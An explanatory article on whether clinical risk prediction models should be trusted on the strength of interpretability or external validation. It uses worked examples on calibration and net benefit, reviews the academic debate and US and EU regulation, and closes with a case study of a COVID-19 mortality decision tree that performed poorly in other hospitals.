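# Interpretability and external validation as grounds for trusting clinical risk models

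## What a clinical risk model is and how it can be judged

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as death after surgery, a heart attack or sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection). Doctors use the probability to help decide who gets a test, an operation or closer monitoring. Some models are short equations that a nurse could work out on paper, and others are machine-learning systems with many thousands of parameters. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that nearly 250,000 articles presenting a new model had appeared by 2024.

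"Risk" normally refers to something in the future, but the field uses the word loosely. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Of these, 122 detected or classified disease the patient already had, and only 46 clearly forecast anything.

One common reason for a hospital to rely on one of these models is that clinicians can read how it works, or can at least get an explanation of its output. Another is that someone has tested it on patients from elsewhere and compared the predicted risks with what happened to them. A model can have either kind of evidence without the other.

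### From a patient's data to a decision

Ruth, an invented patient aged 72, has just had an emergency bowel operation. She has heart failure and a raised creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. Her surgical team uses a model, also invented, to estimate her chance of dying within 30 days. The model starts from −5.0 and adds 0.05 for each year of age over 50, 0.9 for emergency surgery, 0.7 for heart failure and 0.3 for raised creatinine. Ruth's total is −5.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = −2.0. This total is a log-odds, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, so her predicted risk is 12%. A healthy 55-year-old having planned surgery would have a predicted risk below 1%.

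Ruth's predicted risk of 12% means that, if the model is right, about 12 in every 100 patients with her score will die within the month.

To act on the number, the hospital needs a decision threshold, the probability at or above which it intervenes. Suppose it gives a high-dependency bed, with closer monitoring than an ordinary ward, to everyone at 10% or more, so Ruth gets one. The choice of 10% contains a value judgement. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each one that goes to a patient who does have the outcome. The benefit of a correct call therefore counts as nine times the harm of a false alarm. They argue that this ratio should come from medical reasoning and never from searching for the cut-off with the best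 statistics. Reasonable doctors differ over the ratio. For ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

### Reading a model and explaining it

Ruth's model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. For example, anyone can see that being ten years older would add 0.5 to her total, whatever her other inputs.

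Now suppose the hospital replaces the equation with a neural network, which also returns 12% for Ruth. Nobody can follow the arithmetic, so the supplier adds a second method that produces a post hoc explanation, an account after the prediction of how much age, the emergency operation and other inputs contributed to it. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, is the most common method of this kind. Another is LIME, which fits a simple linear model near one prediction. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* likewise distinguishes "intrinsic" from "post-hoc" interpretability, but many papers blur the distinction. In *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) complain that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney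 injury*, a review by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), the most common entry under "interpretability" is SHAP. Readers therefore cannot assume that a model called "interpretable" in a paper's title is one that anyone can read.

The difference matters because a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, whereas Ruth's equation is itself the explanation. Suppose the chart beside her 12% lists age, emergency surgery and heart failure. Her surgeon finds this sensible, so the explanation is plausible, meaning that it fits what clinicians expect. But the network's output may depend mainly on a code for the ward Ruth came from, and the second method may have attributed that effect to age and heart failure because old, sick patients tend to come from that ward. In that case the explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly describe what the model used, and the surgeon at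 the bedside cannot tell. A faithful chart would have shown the ward code, which would have looked absurd and given the surgeon good reason for suspicion.

Clinicians are understandably drawn to plausible explanations. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) write in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that explanations are persuasive when they are intuitive and agree with what the doctor already expects of the patient. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers stressed interpretability while the clinicians looked for clinical plausibility. Even a faithful explanation identifies only what moved the model's output, which may not be what makes the patient ill. For example, lowering Ruth's creatinine would lower her score but might not improve her chance of survival.

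Trust and trustworthiness differ in a similar way. Trust is an attitude that clinicians have, whereas a model is trustworthy if it deserves reliance for a stated use. The same survey reports a sepsis model with LIME explanations where 78% of the people asked were satisfied and 68% had a positive attitude to the explanations. These figures measure trust, and they could be just as high if the model were wrong about half the patients. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, argue that an explanation can persuade while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable. They list discrimination, plausibility, faithfulness, user comprehension and patient benefit as separate properties, each needing its own evidence.

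### Discrimination, calibration and net benefit

Researchers can test a model's predictions on patients whose outcomes are known. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

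Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. The simplest check is the O/E ratio, the number of observed outcomes divided by the number the model expected, where the expected number is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. Above 1, the model underestimates risk. The calibration slope checks the spread. To get it, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions:

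log-odds of outcome = a + b × log-odds of prediction

The coefficient b is the slope, which is ideally 1. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If it is above 1, the predictions are too close to the average.

A model can rank patients well even when it is poorly calibrated, as this invented example shows. A small hospital has 300 surgical patients in three groups, and the model's predictions match the deaths exactly. The last column shows each prediction doubled.

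| Group | Patients | Deaths | Predicted risk | Doubled risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Middle | 100 | 15 | 15% | 30% |
| High | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% |

Fifty patients died and 250 survived, so there are 12,500 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died had the higher prediction in 6,825 pairs, and the two predictions were tied in 3,850. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (6,825 + 1,925)/12,500 = 0.70. Doubling every prediction keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays at exactly 0.70. But expected deaths rise from 50 to 100, and the O/E ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. The calibration slope drops to about 0.8, because doubling shifts the high group further on the log-odds scale than the low group. A doctor using the doubled predictions would tell a patient in the high group that death is more likely than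 not, although 70 out of 100 such patients survive.

What this does to decisions depends on the threshold, and net benefit (NB) is the measure that brings the threshold in:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the decision threshold. TP (true positives) counts the patients at or above the threshold who have the outcome, and FP (false positives) counts those at or above it who do not. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so nine false positives offset one true positive, the same ratio the hospital accepted for Ruth.

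With the original predictions and a 10% threshold, the middle and high groups get beds. That gives 45 true positives and 155 false positives, so NB = 0.150 − 0.057 = 0.093. With doubled predictions, all 300 patients reach the threshold and NB = 0.167 − 0.093 = 0.074, the same as giving everyone a bed without using a model. Doubling the predictions therefore makes the model worthless for this decision without changing its AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would steer even women at extreme risk away from cancer surgery but leave the AUROC unchanged.

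ADNEX was tested in 894 women whose data played no part in building it. It had an AUROC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93, but its O/E ratio was 1.23, meaning 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. At the 10% threshold it produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives, for an NB of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery. The gain is small despite the high AUROC because nearly half the women had cancer, and someone willing to accept nine unnecessary operations per cancer would lose little by operating on everyone. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that no AUROC value is enough to show that a model is useful. They ask that its NB be higher than that of treating everyone and that of treating no one, which is zero.

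Any of these figures can also hide differences in how the model performs across groups. The O/E ratio could be 1 even if the model underestimates risk for poor patients and overestimates it for rich ones. Stratified validation can reveal this by reporting results on outside patients separately for each group, such as each fifth of the population by deprivation or each level of comorbidity (the illnesses a patient has besides the one in question).

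### Which patients the test uses

Internal validation tests a model on people from the same population that supplied the development data. Researchers hold back a random portion of the data for testing, rotate through the data (cross-validation), or repeatedly draw new samples from it (bootstrapping). This catches a model that has fitted the noise in its development data. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* treats internal validation as the minimum. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends resampling over a single random split, which wastes data.

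External validation measures a fixed model's performance on patients from another place, period or setting. Temporal validation uses later patients at the same hospital, while geographic validation uses patients from another hospital, region or country. Temporal validation is the weaker test because much about a hospital, such as its laboratory and coding habits, may stay the same from one year to the next. Recruiting at many hospitals does not by itself make a validation external. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, found that some developers had pooled patients from several centres and then divided them at random, which is internal validation.

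A prostate-cancer model from Oslo, which predicts whether the disease has reached the lymph nodes, had both kinds of external test. *Development and evaluation of a lymph node invasion risk prediction model* reports an AUROC of 0.80 in later patients at the same hospital and 0.83 at San Raffaele in Italy. At St. Olav's, another Norwegian hospital, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. The AUROC for the three cohorts combined was 0.75, close to the internal result, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know how poorly the model performed at St. Olav's.

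A model's calibration can worsen even when it still ranks patients well by risk. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, a model tested on more recent patients had an AUROC of 0.79 and a nearly perfect calibration slope of 0.99. But it underestimated risk on average, with the true odds of the outcome about a third higher than predicted, probably because the outcome had become more common.

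### How often papers offer explanations and external tests

In intensive care, studies of risk models include explanations more than twice as often as external validation. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI models for adults with sepsis. Of these, 64 included some form of explanation, 27 included an external validation, 38 assessed calibration, and three evaluated a model prospectively. Shi and colleagues reviewed 47 kidney-injury studies, of which 33 used explanation methods and 14 validated a model externally. In the kidney-injury studies that allowed a comparison, the AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on outside patients.

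In the chronic kidney disease literature, by contrast, explanation methods and external validation are both scarce. Suleiman and colleagues found explicit explanation methods in 16 of 169 studies, geographic or institutional validation in 17, and a test on an independent cohort in four. For surgery, *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found explanation methods in about a third of 190 studies, but its search stopped at June 2023 and the practice may have spread since.

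Rates of external validation also depend on what a reviewer counts as external validation. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, on gestational diabetes, classes 12 of 103 models as externally validated. Nine of those 12 had been tested only on data from a different period at the same centre, and no independent research group had tested any of the 12. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* reports a higher rate, 46% of models, but much of that validation work covered only a few scores, one of which was the subject of 16 studies.

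*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) gives the broadest count of external validations. A keyword search identified them in 604 of 4,354 abstracts on clinical prediction models from 2025 (13.9%), the highest share in any year since 2001. However, when Alpers and Westphal read 90 apparent cases from 2021 in full, 18.9% only discussed external validation as future work.

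Explanations are hardly ever tested on outside data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart* (2026) covers 20 studies of explainable models for heart failure that has not yet caused symptoms. Four of the studies tested their model on outside data, and one of those four reported that the explanations looked similar in the new patients. None of the 20 compared explanations between men and women or between ethnic groups.

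## The proposal to rely on validation instead of explanation

In intensive care, researchers explain their models more often than they validate them externally. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) advised against requiring explanations from AI used in the clinic and recommended rigorous internal and external validation instead. Four months earlier, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) had criticised what they saw as an emerging near-consensus in favour of explainable AI among academics, governments and civil society groups.

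### The argument step by step

Supporters of explanations expect them to win the trust of healthcare staff, make a system's decision process transparent and perhaps reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues accept these goals but dispute that explanations are the way to achieve them.

Their next premise is that current methods are unlikely to reach the goals in decisions about one patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), which defends explanations, restates the argument that they can help people who study a model's behaviour in general, but that a clinician with a single case often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on an unwarranted intuition. The neural network that scored Ruth depended mainly on a ward code. A developer can look through thousands of explanations, refit the network without the code and see how its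 accuracy changes, but Ruth's surgeon has one chart, a few minutes and no access to the network.

The remaining premise is that validation is a "more direct" way to reach the same goals. An explanation supports relying on a model only if the chart describes the model correctly, the process it describes is medically sound, and that process produces accurate risks. An analyst can check the accuracy of the risks without establishing the first two conditions, by comparing predicted risks with actual deaths.

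The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ghassemi and colleagues write about current methods and recommend validation "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so a better method could change their advice. They also object to making explanations a requirement, so a hospital could follow their advice and still show its doctors explanations.

Validation serves some of the three goals much better than others. It gives clinicians good grounds for trust, and it directly measures one kind of bias if analysts report the results by group. But a network that has passed ten external validations is no more transparent than before. This matters little to people who want transparency only as a route to safe predictions, but validation does not provide the reasons that others think patients are owed.

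Validation also cannot establish that a score is right for a single patient. Even if the model's 12% is well calibrated, Ruth may have a rare condition that makes the score wrong for her. Validation still has an advantage, because analysts can measure how far off the predictions are on average, whereas the surgeon usually has no estimate of how often the charts are wrong.

### Plausible but wrong, or true but redundant

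The claim that explanations fail combines two objections. An explanation can be plausible but wrong about the model, or it can be correct but add nothing to the prediction or to what the clinician already knew. A better explanation method would address the first objection but might not address the second.

Babic and colleagues trace the errors to the way post hoc methods typically work. An algorithm fits a simple function to the predictions of the opaque model, or "black box", rather than to the original data. The supplier then presents this function as the explanation. Its outputs closely match the black box's, but the match cannot be perfect, because then the two would be identical.

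An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose heart failure and raised creatinine each occur in half of a hospital's patients, independently of each other. A network adds 1.4 to the log-odds of death when a patient has both conditions, and nothing when a patient has only one. The best-fitting additive explanation (by least squares) assigns 0.7 to each condition and subtracts 0.35 from everyone's total. For a man with heart failure and normal creatinine, the explanation shows heart failure doubling his odds of death, since e^0.7 ≈ 2, but the network added nothing for it. A sound model would have raised his risk, because heart failure is dangerous, so his cardiologist would probably accept the explanation and miss the network's mistake.

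Babic and colleagues call what the cardiologist gets from such a chart "ersatz understanding". They accept that approximations of this kind can help researchers generate hypotheses, but they object to regulators requiring such approximations before a product can go on sale.

An explanation can also be redundant. Ruth's original equation faithfully explains her score, but her surgeon, having just operated on her and read her notes, already knew all four facts that went into it.

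Even so, a faithful explanation can be useful when the decision is close. Without the 0.3 that the equation adds for raised creatinine, Ruth's total would be −2.3 and her risk 9%, just below the 10% threshold for a high-dependency bed. Her bed therefore depends on one blood result, and a surgeon who noticed this might repeat the test.

Both criticisms affect how much a sensible-looking chart should reassure a clinician. Suppose 10% of a model's predictions are badly wrong, and 90% of the sound ones come with a sensible-looking chart. If 85% of the bad predictions also come with one, seeing such a chart lowers the chance that the prediction is bad only from 10% to 9.5%. If 20% of the bad predictions come with one, the chance falls to 2.4%. An explanation is therefore a good safety check only if bad predictions usually produce odd-looking explanations.

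Developers rarely collect evidence on whether explanations help clinicians. In the chronic kidney disease literature, Suleiman and colleagues found no study that had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians. The studies that used explanation methods generally did not test whether the explanations changed decisions or improved accuracy. Two studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explicit explanation method. Other researchers have tested experimentally whether explanations help clinicians recognise a flawed model.

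### Which objections also apply to interpretable models

Babic and colleagues mainly criticize post hoc explanations and largely exempt interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged developers to use such models from the start.

Two more of their objections apply only to post hoc methods. The first is that the explanations can be unstable. A tiny change to the input, such as a few pixels of an image, can produce a very different explanation, whereas Ruth's equation adds 0.7 for heart failure every time. The second concerns accountability after a harmful error. Investigators who rely on a post hoc explanation may pursue a reason that played no part in the prediction, but with an equation they can redo the sum.

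Redundancy affects interpretable models too, as Ruth's equation showed. A more basic limit is that nobody can tell by reading a model whether its predicted risks are too high or too low. If the developers had set the constant in Ruth's equation to −4.3 instead of −5.0, every input would make the same contribution and look just as sensible, but her predicted risk would be 21% instead of 12%. Someone has to count the deaths at a particular hospital to find out which constant is right there, because it cannot be determined from medical knowledge.

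Readable models can also mislead people about causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated the problem with simulated patients, for whom they had set the causes of kidney disease themselves. They trained a machine-learning model on 20,000 patients and tested it on 100,000 more from the same simulation. Its AUROC was 0.80 and it was well calibrated. They then used SHAP to see how it worked, and compared the result with the causes they had built in:

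- **Smoking** contributed least to the predictions, although it was a cause of kidney disease. It acted by raising blood pressure, and the model already had each patient's blood pressure.
- **Insulin** contributed most, although it had no effect on the kidneys. Diabetes caused both the kidney disease and the insulin prescriptions, and the model had no record of who had diabetes.
- **Age** appeared to lower the risk, although in the simulation it raised it. The reason was that the model had learned only from hospital patients.

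The result for age is the least intuitive, so here is an invented example. Among 1,000 younger people 20 have kidney disease, and among 1,000 older people 60 do. Everyone with the disease goes to hospital. Of those without it, 5% of the younger people and 50% of the older people are in hospital for other reasons. The hospital then holds 69 younger patients, of whom 20 (29%) have kidney disease, and 530 older patients, of whom 60 (11%) do. Older age is therefore associated with lower risk among hospital patients, even though it is associated with higher risk in the whole population.

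SHAP described the model accurately in this simulation, but it would be a mistake to use its output to guide treatment or to judge whether the model is sound. A doctor who stopped patients' insulin to lower their scores would probably harm them, and one who rejected the model because of the SHAP result for age would lose accurate predictions. Carriero and colleagues stress that the same holds for models that are transparent by design, since the coefficients of an ordinary regression also describe associations.

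But their example shows a use for explanation. A careful reader who saw the reversed effect of age would be wary of moving the model from the hospital to a general practice, where the relationship would probably not hold. External validation in general practice could reveal this too, but only after someone had collected the data.

Another objection is that requiring explanation reduces accuracy. According to Babic and colleagues, a rule that allowed only interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning, and a rule that demanded post hoc explanations would push developers towards models that are easy to approximate. They expect the greatest loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences. Complex models often have little advantage when the data are structured and the inputs are few and meaningful. Many clinical risk models use data like this, so the objection is weaker for them.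 Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to interpret as conventional clinical scores.

In one type of case, Babic and colleagues prefer an interpretable model even if it is less accurate, because fairness requires rules that people can inspect in advance. Their example is a system that decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. The decision about Ruth's high-dependency bed seems to be another such case, if there are fewer beds than patients who need them.

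### The comparison with drugs

Defenders of black-box models often point out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands, a comparison the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and their justification was that it worked. London concluded that a model's empirically verified accuracy can likewise matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its output.

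Babic and colleagues add that most doctors do not examine the evidence for a drug themselves, but know that the regulator approved it and that other experts have scrutinised it. On this view, a doctor can reasonably rely on a medical AI system in the same way, by trusting the people who checked it.

Cinà and colleagues think the analogy is misguided because medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, for example, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. They add that not knowing how a treatment works is unsatisfactory, and that a tool should be transparent if this can be achieved with acceptable drawbacks.

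Another weakness of the analogy with drugs is that a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local laboratories, coding habits and admission policies. The Oslo prostate-cancer model, for example, did well at one outside hospital and hardly beat chance at another. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug.

The other weakness of the comparison with drugs is that doctors accept unexplained drugs because trials have shown that patients who take them do better, whereas external validation shows only that a model's predictions match outcomes. Patients may gain nothing from an accurate prediction if it does not change their care. The comparison therefore supports clinical trials more than it supports external validation. Babic and colleagues do ask for trials, at least for higher-risk products, because they want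 to know how a system performs when its intended users operate it. Few models have come close to meeting that standard, and even prospective evaluation was rare in the sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed.

### Does validation leave people without control?

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanation is no substitute for rigorous evaluation. They regard the choice between the two as a false dichotomy, because a hospital can insist on thorough evaluation and decide separately whether it also needs explanations. But they also claim that validation alone cannot prevent a "loss of control" and that explanation can help prevent it.

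They do not define loss of control exactly, but they list their worries about AI. It may be biased against some groups of patients, become unreliable when the input data change, or depend on spurious correlations. Hospitals can also adopt it very quickly and on a large scale. They also fear that clinicians who cannot question a model will become "mere executors" of interventions that others have proved effective.

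Explanation is a weaker safeguard against prejudice than validation. A faithful chart might show that a model does not use deprivation, and the model might still underestimate risk for poor patients. Validation stratified by deprivation would reveal the underestimate.

Explanation has an advantage over validation in detecting spurious correlations, provided it is faithful, because it can reveal that a model relies on a ward code before the model is used at another hospital. Internal validation would miss the problem because the ward code does predict deaths at the original hospital. External validation might find it, but only if the other hospital used its wards differently.

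Validation can be slow to show that the data have changed after a model has gone into use. The small hospital in the earlier example expected 50 deaths among 300 surgical patients. Even with a perfect model, the number of deaths would usually vary by chance between 38 and 62. If 60 patients died, a fifth more than predicted, the hospital could not be confident that the model had gone wrong.

An explanation might reveal some changes on the first day. For example, if the laboratory began to report creatinine in different units, creatinine might dominate every explanation. But an automatic check on the range of each input would catch that too. And if the patients were sicker in some way that the model's inputs did not capture, the explanations would look normal.

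Cinà and colleagues also think the argument about single patients applies mainly to images, where a highlighted region does not show what the model recognised in it. In a health record each input has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, the clinician can consider whether that makes sense. This is true, but clear inputs do not make an explanation faithful. In the invented example, "heart failure" was a clear input and the chart was still wrong about the network.

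Babic and colleagues also suggest giving clinicians some control by letting them change the inputs and see what the model returns. The answer comes from the model itself, not from an approximation. If the cardiologist had removed heart failure from the man's record, the predicted risk would have stayed the same, making the network's mistake obvious. This method shows how the model responds to a particular change, but the clinician has to think of which change to try.

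Cinà and colleagues also defend explanation as a way to filter out models before expensive trials, though they have softened this claim. The preprint *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) described explanation as "our main tool against loss of control" and said that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. The 2025 version calls explanation "a useful tool" and says that developers may discard models for this reason. Neither version gives figures. The simulation by Carriero and colleagues is a reason for caution, because such a filter could have rejected their well-calibrated model over its result for age. Cinà also declared working part-time during the research at Pacmed, a company that develops medical AI.

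Their argument still shows that validation leaves a gap, because it is done periodically and on groups of patients, while a clinician has to decide now about one person. Explanation is one way to fill that gap, along with input checks, trying different inputs and the clinician's own examination of the patient.

### What the law accepts as a safeguard

US law allows readability to stand in for an official review of a model's performance. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

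1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that meets all four can go on sale without the regulator examining any evidence that it is accurate.

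In non-binding guidance last revised on 29 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) interprets "the basis" in these conditions as including more than the model's logic. It recommends that suppliers describe the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies in plain language, and identify patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. Clinicians can then judge whether the evidence fits their own patients.

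External and stratified validation therefore have a role in the exemption, but as information for the clinician to read. The guidance sets no minimum performance level, and suppliers may use another approach if it also allows an independent review. This leaves busy doctors to do a review that the agency would do for a regulated device.

In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the supplier has not adequately disclosed the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. FDA therefore objects to both the missing explanation and the missing detail about validation.

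FDA does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, even if a professional could understand its basis, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it and people under pressure tend to over-rely on automated advice. In two of FDA's examples, software predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software predicts future events in general, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. A sepsis alarm is also a device. Ruth's equation might be one too, even though anyone can follow it, if her team had to decide on her bed immediately.

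The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the 2026 guidance update as allowing more products onto the market without premarket review. Regulation as a device doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most medical AI devices had reached the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial.

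A separate US rule has required suppliers to disclose how they tested their models, but the government is about to withdraw it. The rule covers certified health-record software, which supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. It was meant to let clinical users assess algorithms for qualities such as validity, fairness and safety. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include the intended population, the data used to train the tool, its known limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

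This disclosure became known as the AI "model card", and a new rule, HTI-5, abolishes it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised HTI-5 in October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but it still removes the model card. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect at the end of December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

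Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, at the proposal stage, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Critics of explanations similarly object that evidence of benefit is missing. But the model card carried the validation results that Ghassemi and colleagues want clinicians to rely on. Suppliers that want the FDA exemption still have a reason to publish such results, but that reason rests only on non-binding recommendations.

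The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both interpretable output and evidence of performance from high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Suppliers must design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and so that a person can oversee and override it. They must also declare its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the demand in Europe and the United States as auditability as well as accuracy, meaning that an organisation must be able to show how it reached a decision.

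The Act does not require an interpretable model or any particular explanation method. Cinà and colleagues similarly favour leaving the choice of method open, but would have regulators ask suppliers to justify it. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They are due to start in August 2027 under the Act as adopted, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

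## A readable COVID-19 death model that failed in other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Yan and colleagues (2020) published *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. The model is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that uses three blood tests to predict whether a patient will die. They worked from the records of 485 patients in the Wuhan region of China and reported that the tree was more than 90% accurate about ten days before the outcome. A doctor can follow the whole tree in a few seconds, so it needs no post hoc explanation and avoids most of the objections to black boxes.

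### One patient and three blood tests

The tests measure lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), C-reactive protein (CRP) and the share of white blood cells that are lymphocytes. The tree works like this:

1. If LDH is above 365 units per litre, it predicts death.
2. If LDH is lower and CRP is below 41.2 mg per litre, it predicts survival.
3. If LDH is lower but CRP is not, it predicts survival when lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white cells, and death otherwise.

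Daniel is a hypothetical 62-year-old patient with diabetes. On admission, his LDH is 320, his CRP is 90 and 11% of his white cells are lymphocytes. His LDH is low enough that the tree tests his CRP next. His CRP is too high for a prediction of survival at that step, so the tree tests his lymphocytes. These are too low, so it predicts that he will die.

Each step is medically plausible. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* links LDH to tissue damage, CRP to inflammation and the lymphocyte percentage to a disordered immune system. In blood samples from Italian patients, Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, found higher LDH and lower lymphocyte counts in those with more severe COVID-19. CRP did not follow severity, and it was highest in people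 critically ill with something else. Still, a doctor looking at Daniel's results would see tissue damage, inflammation and a weak immune response, and would have little reason to doubt the prediction.

The tree predicts only whether a patient will die, without giving a probability. A hospital therefore cannot choose its own risk threshold, as Ruth's hospital did, and an analyst cannot check whether the model overestimates risk.

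### A test set with 13 deaths

Yan and colleagues developed the tree on 351 patients who had all three measurements and tested it on 110 others. It predicted 16 deaths in the test set, including all 13 that occurred. But 13 deaths are far fewer than the 100 that statisticians recommend for an external validation. If the tree had missed one, the share of deaths it predicted would have dropped from 100% to 92%.

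Other researchers then checked how much the result depended on luck. They trained 1,000 trees with the same three tests and the same method, each on a different random 70% of the development patients, and ran them all on the same 110 people. All the trees were as easy to read as the original, but their performance varied. The share of predicted deaths that were real (the precision) averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, which put the published tree, at 13 out of 16, at the top of the range. The share of deaths that a tree predicted (the sensitivity) averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.62 to 1. Some trees missed a third of the deaths even one day before the outcome.

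Another problem was that the main test used each patient's last complete blood sample, which for those who died could have been taken shortly before death. A hospital deciding who needs a bed has only the sample taken at admission, when the outcome is much harder to predict.

### The tree in five other groups of patients

Several teams tested the tree on their own patients or on published data. Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, 2022) applied it to a Dutch hospital cohort and to French intensive care patients. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, 2020) tested it in London. Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (*Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, 2021) tested it in Chicago. Makhija,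 Bhatia and colleagues (*Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, 2021) tested it in Delhi.

| Cohort | Patients | Deaths | AUROC of the tree | AUROC of age alone | Deaths caught | Predicted deaths that were real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 305 | 61 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 53 of 61 | 53 of 200 |
| France (intensive care) | 116 | 42 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 100 |
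| London | 411 | 115 | 0.58 | 0.76 | not reported | not reported |
| Chicago | 145 | not reported | 0.69 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Delhi | 120 | 25 | 0.77 | not reported | 22 of 25 | 22 of 55 |

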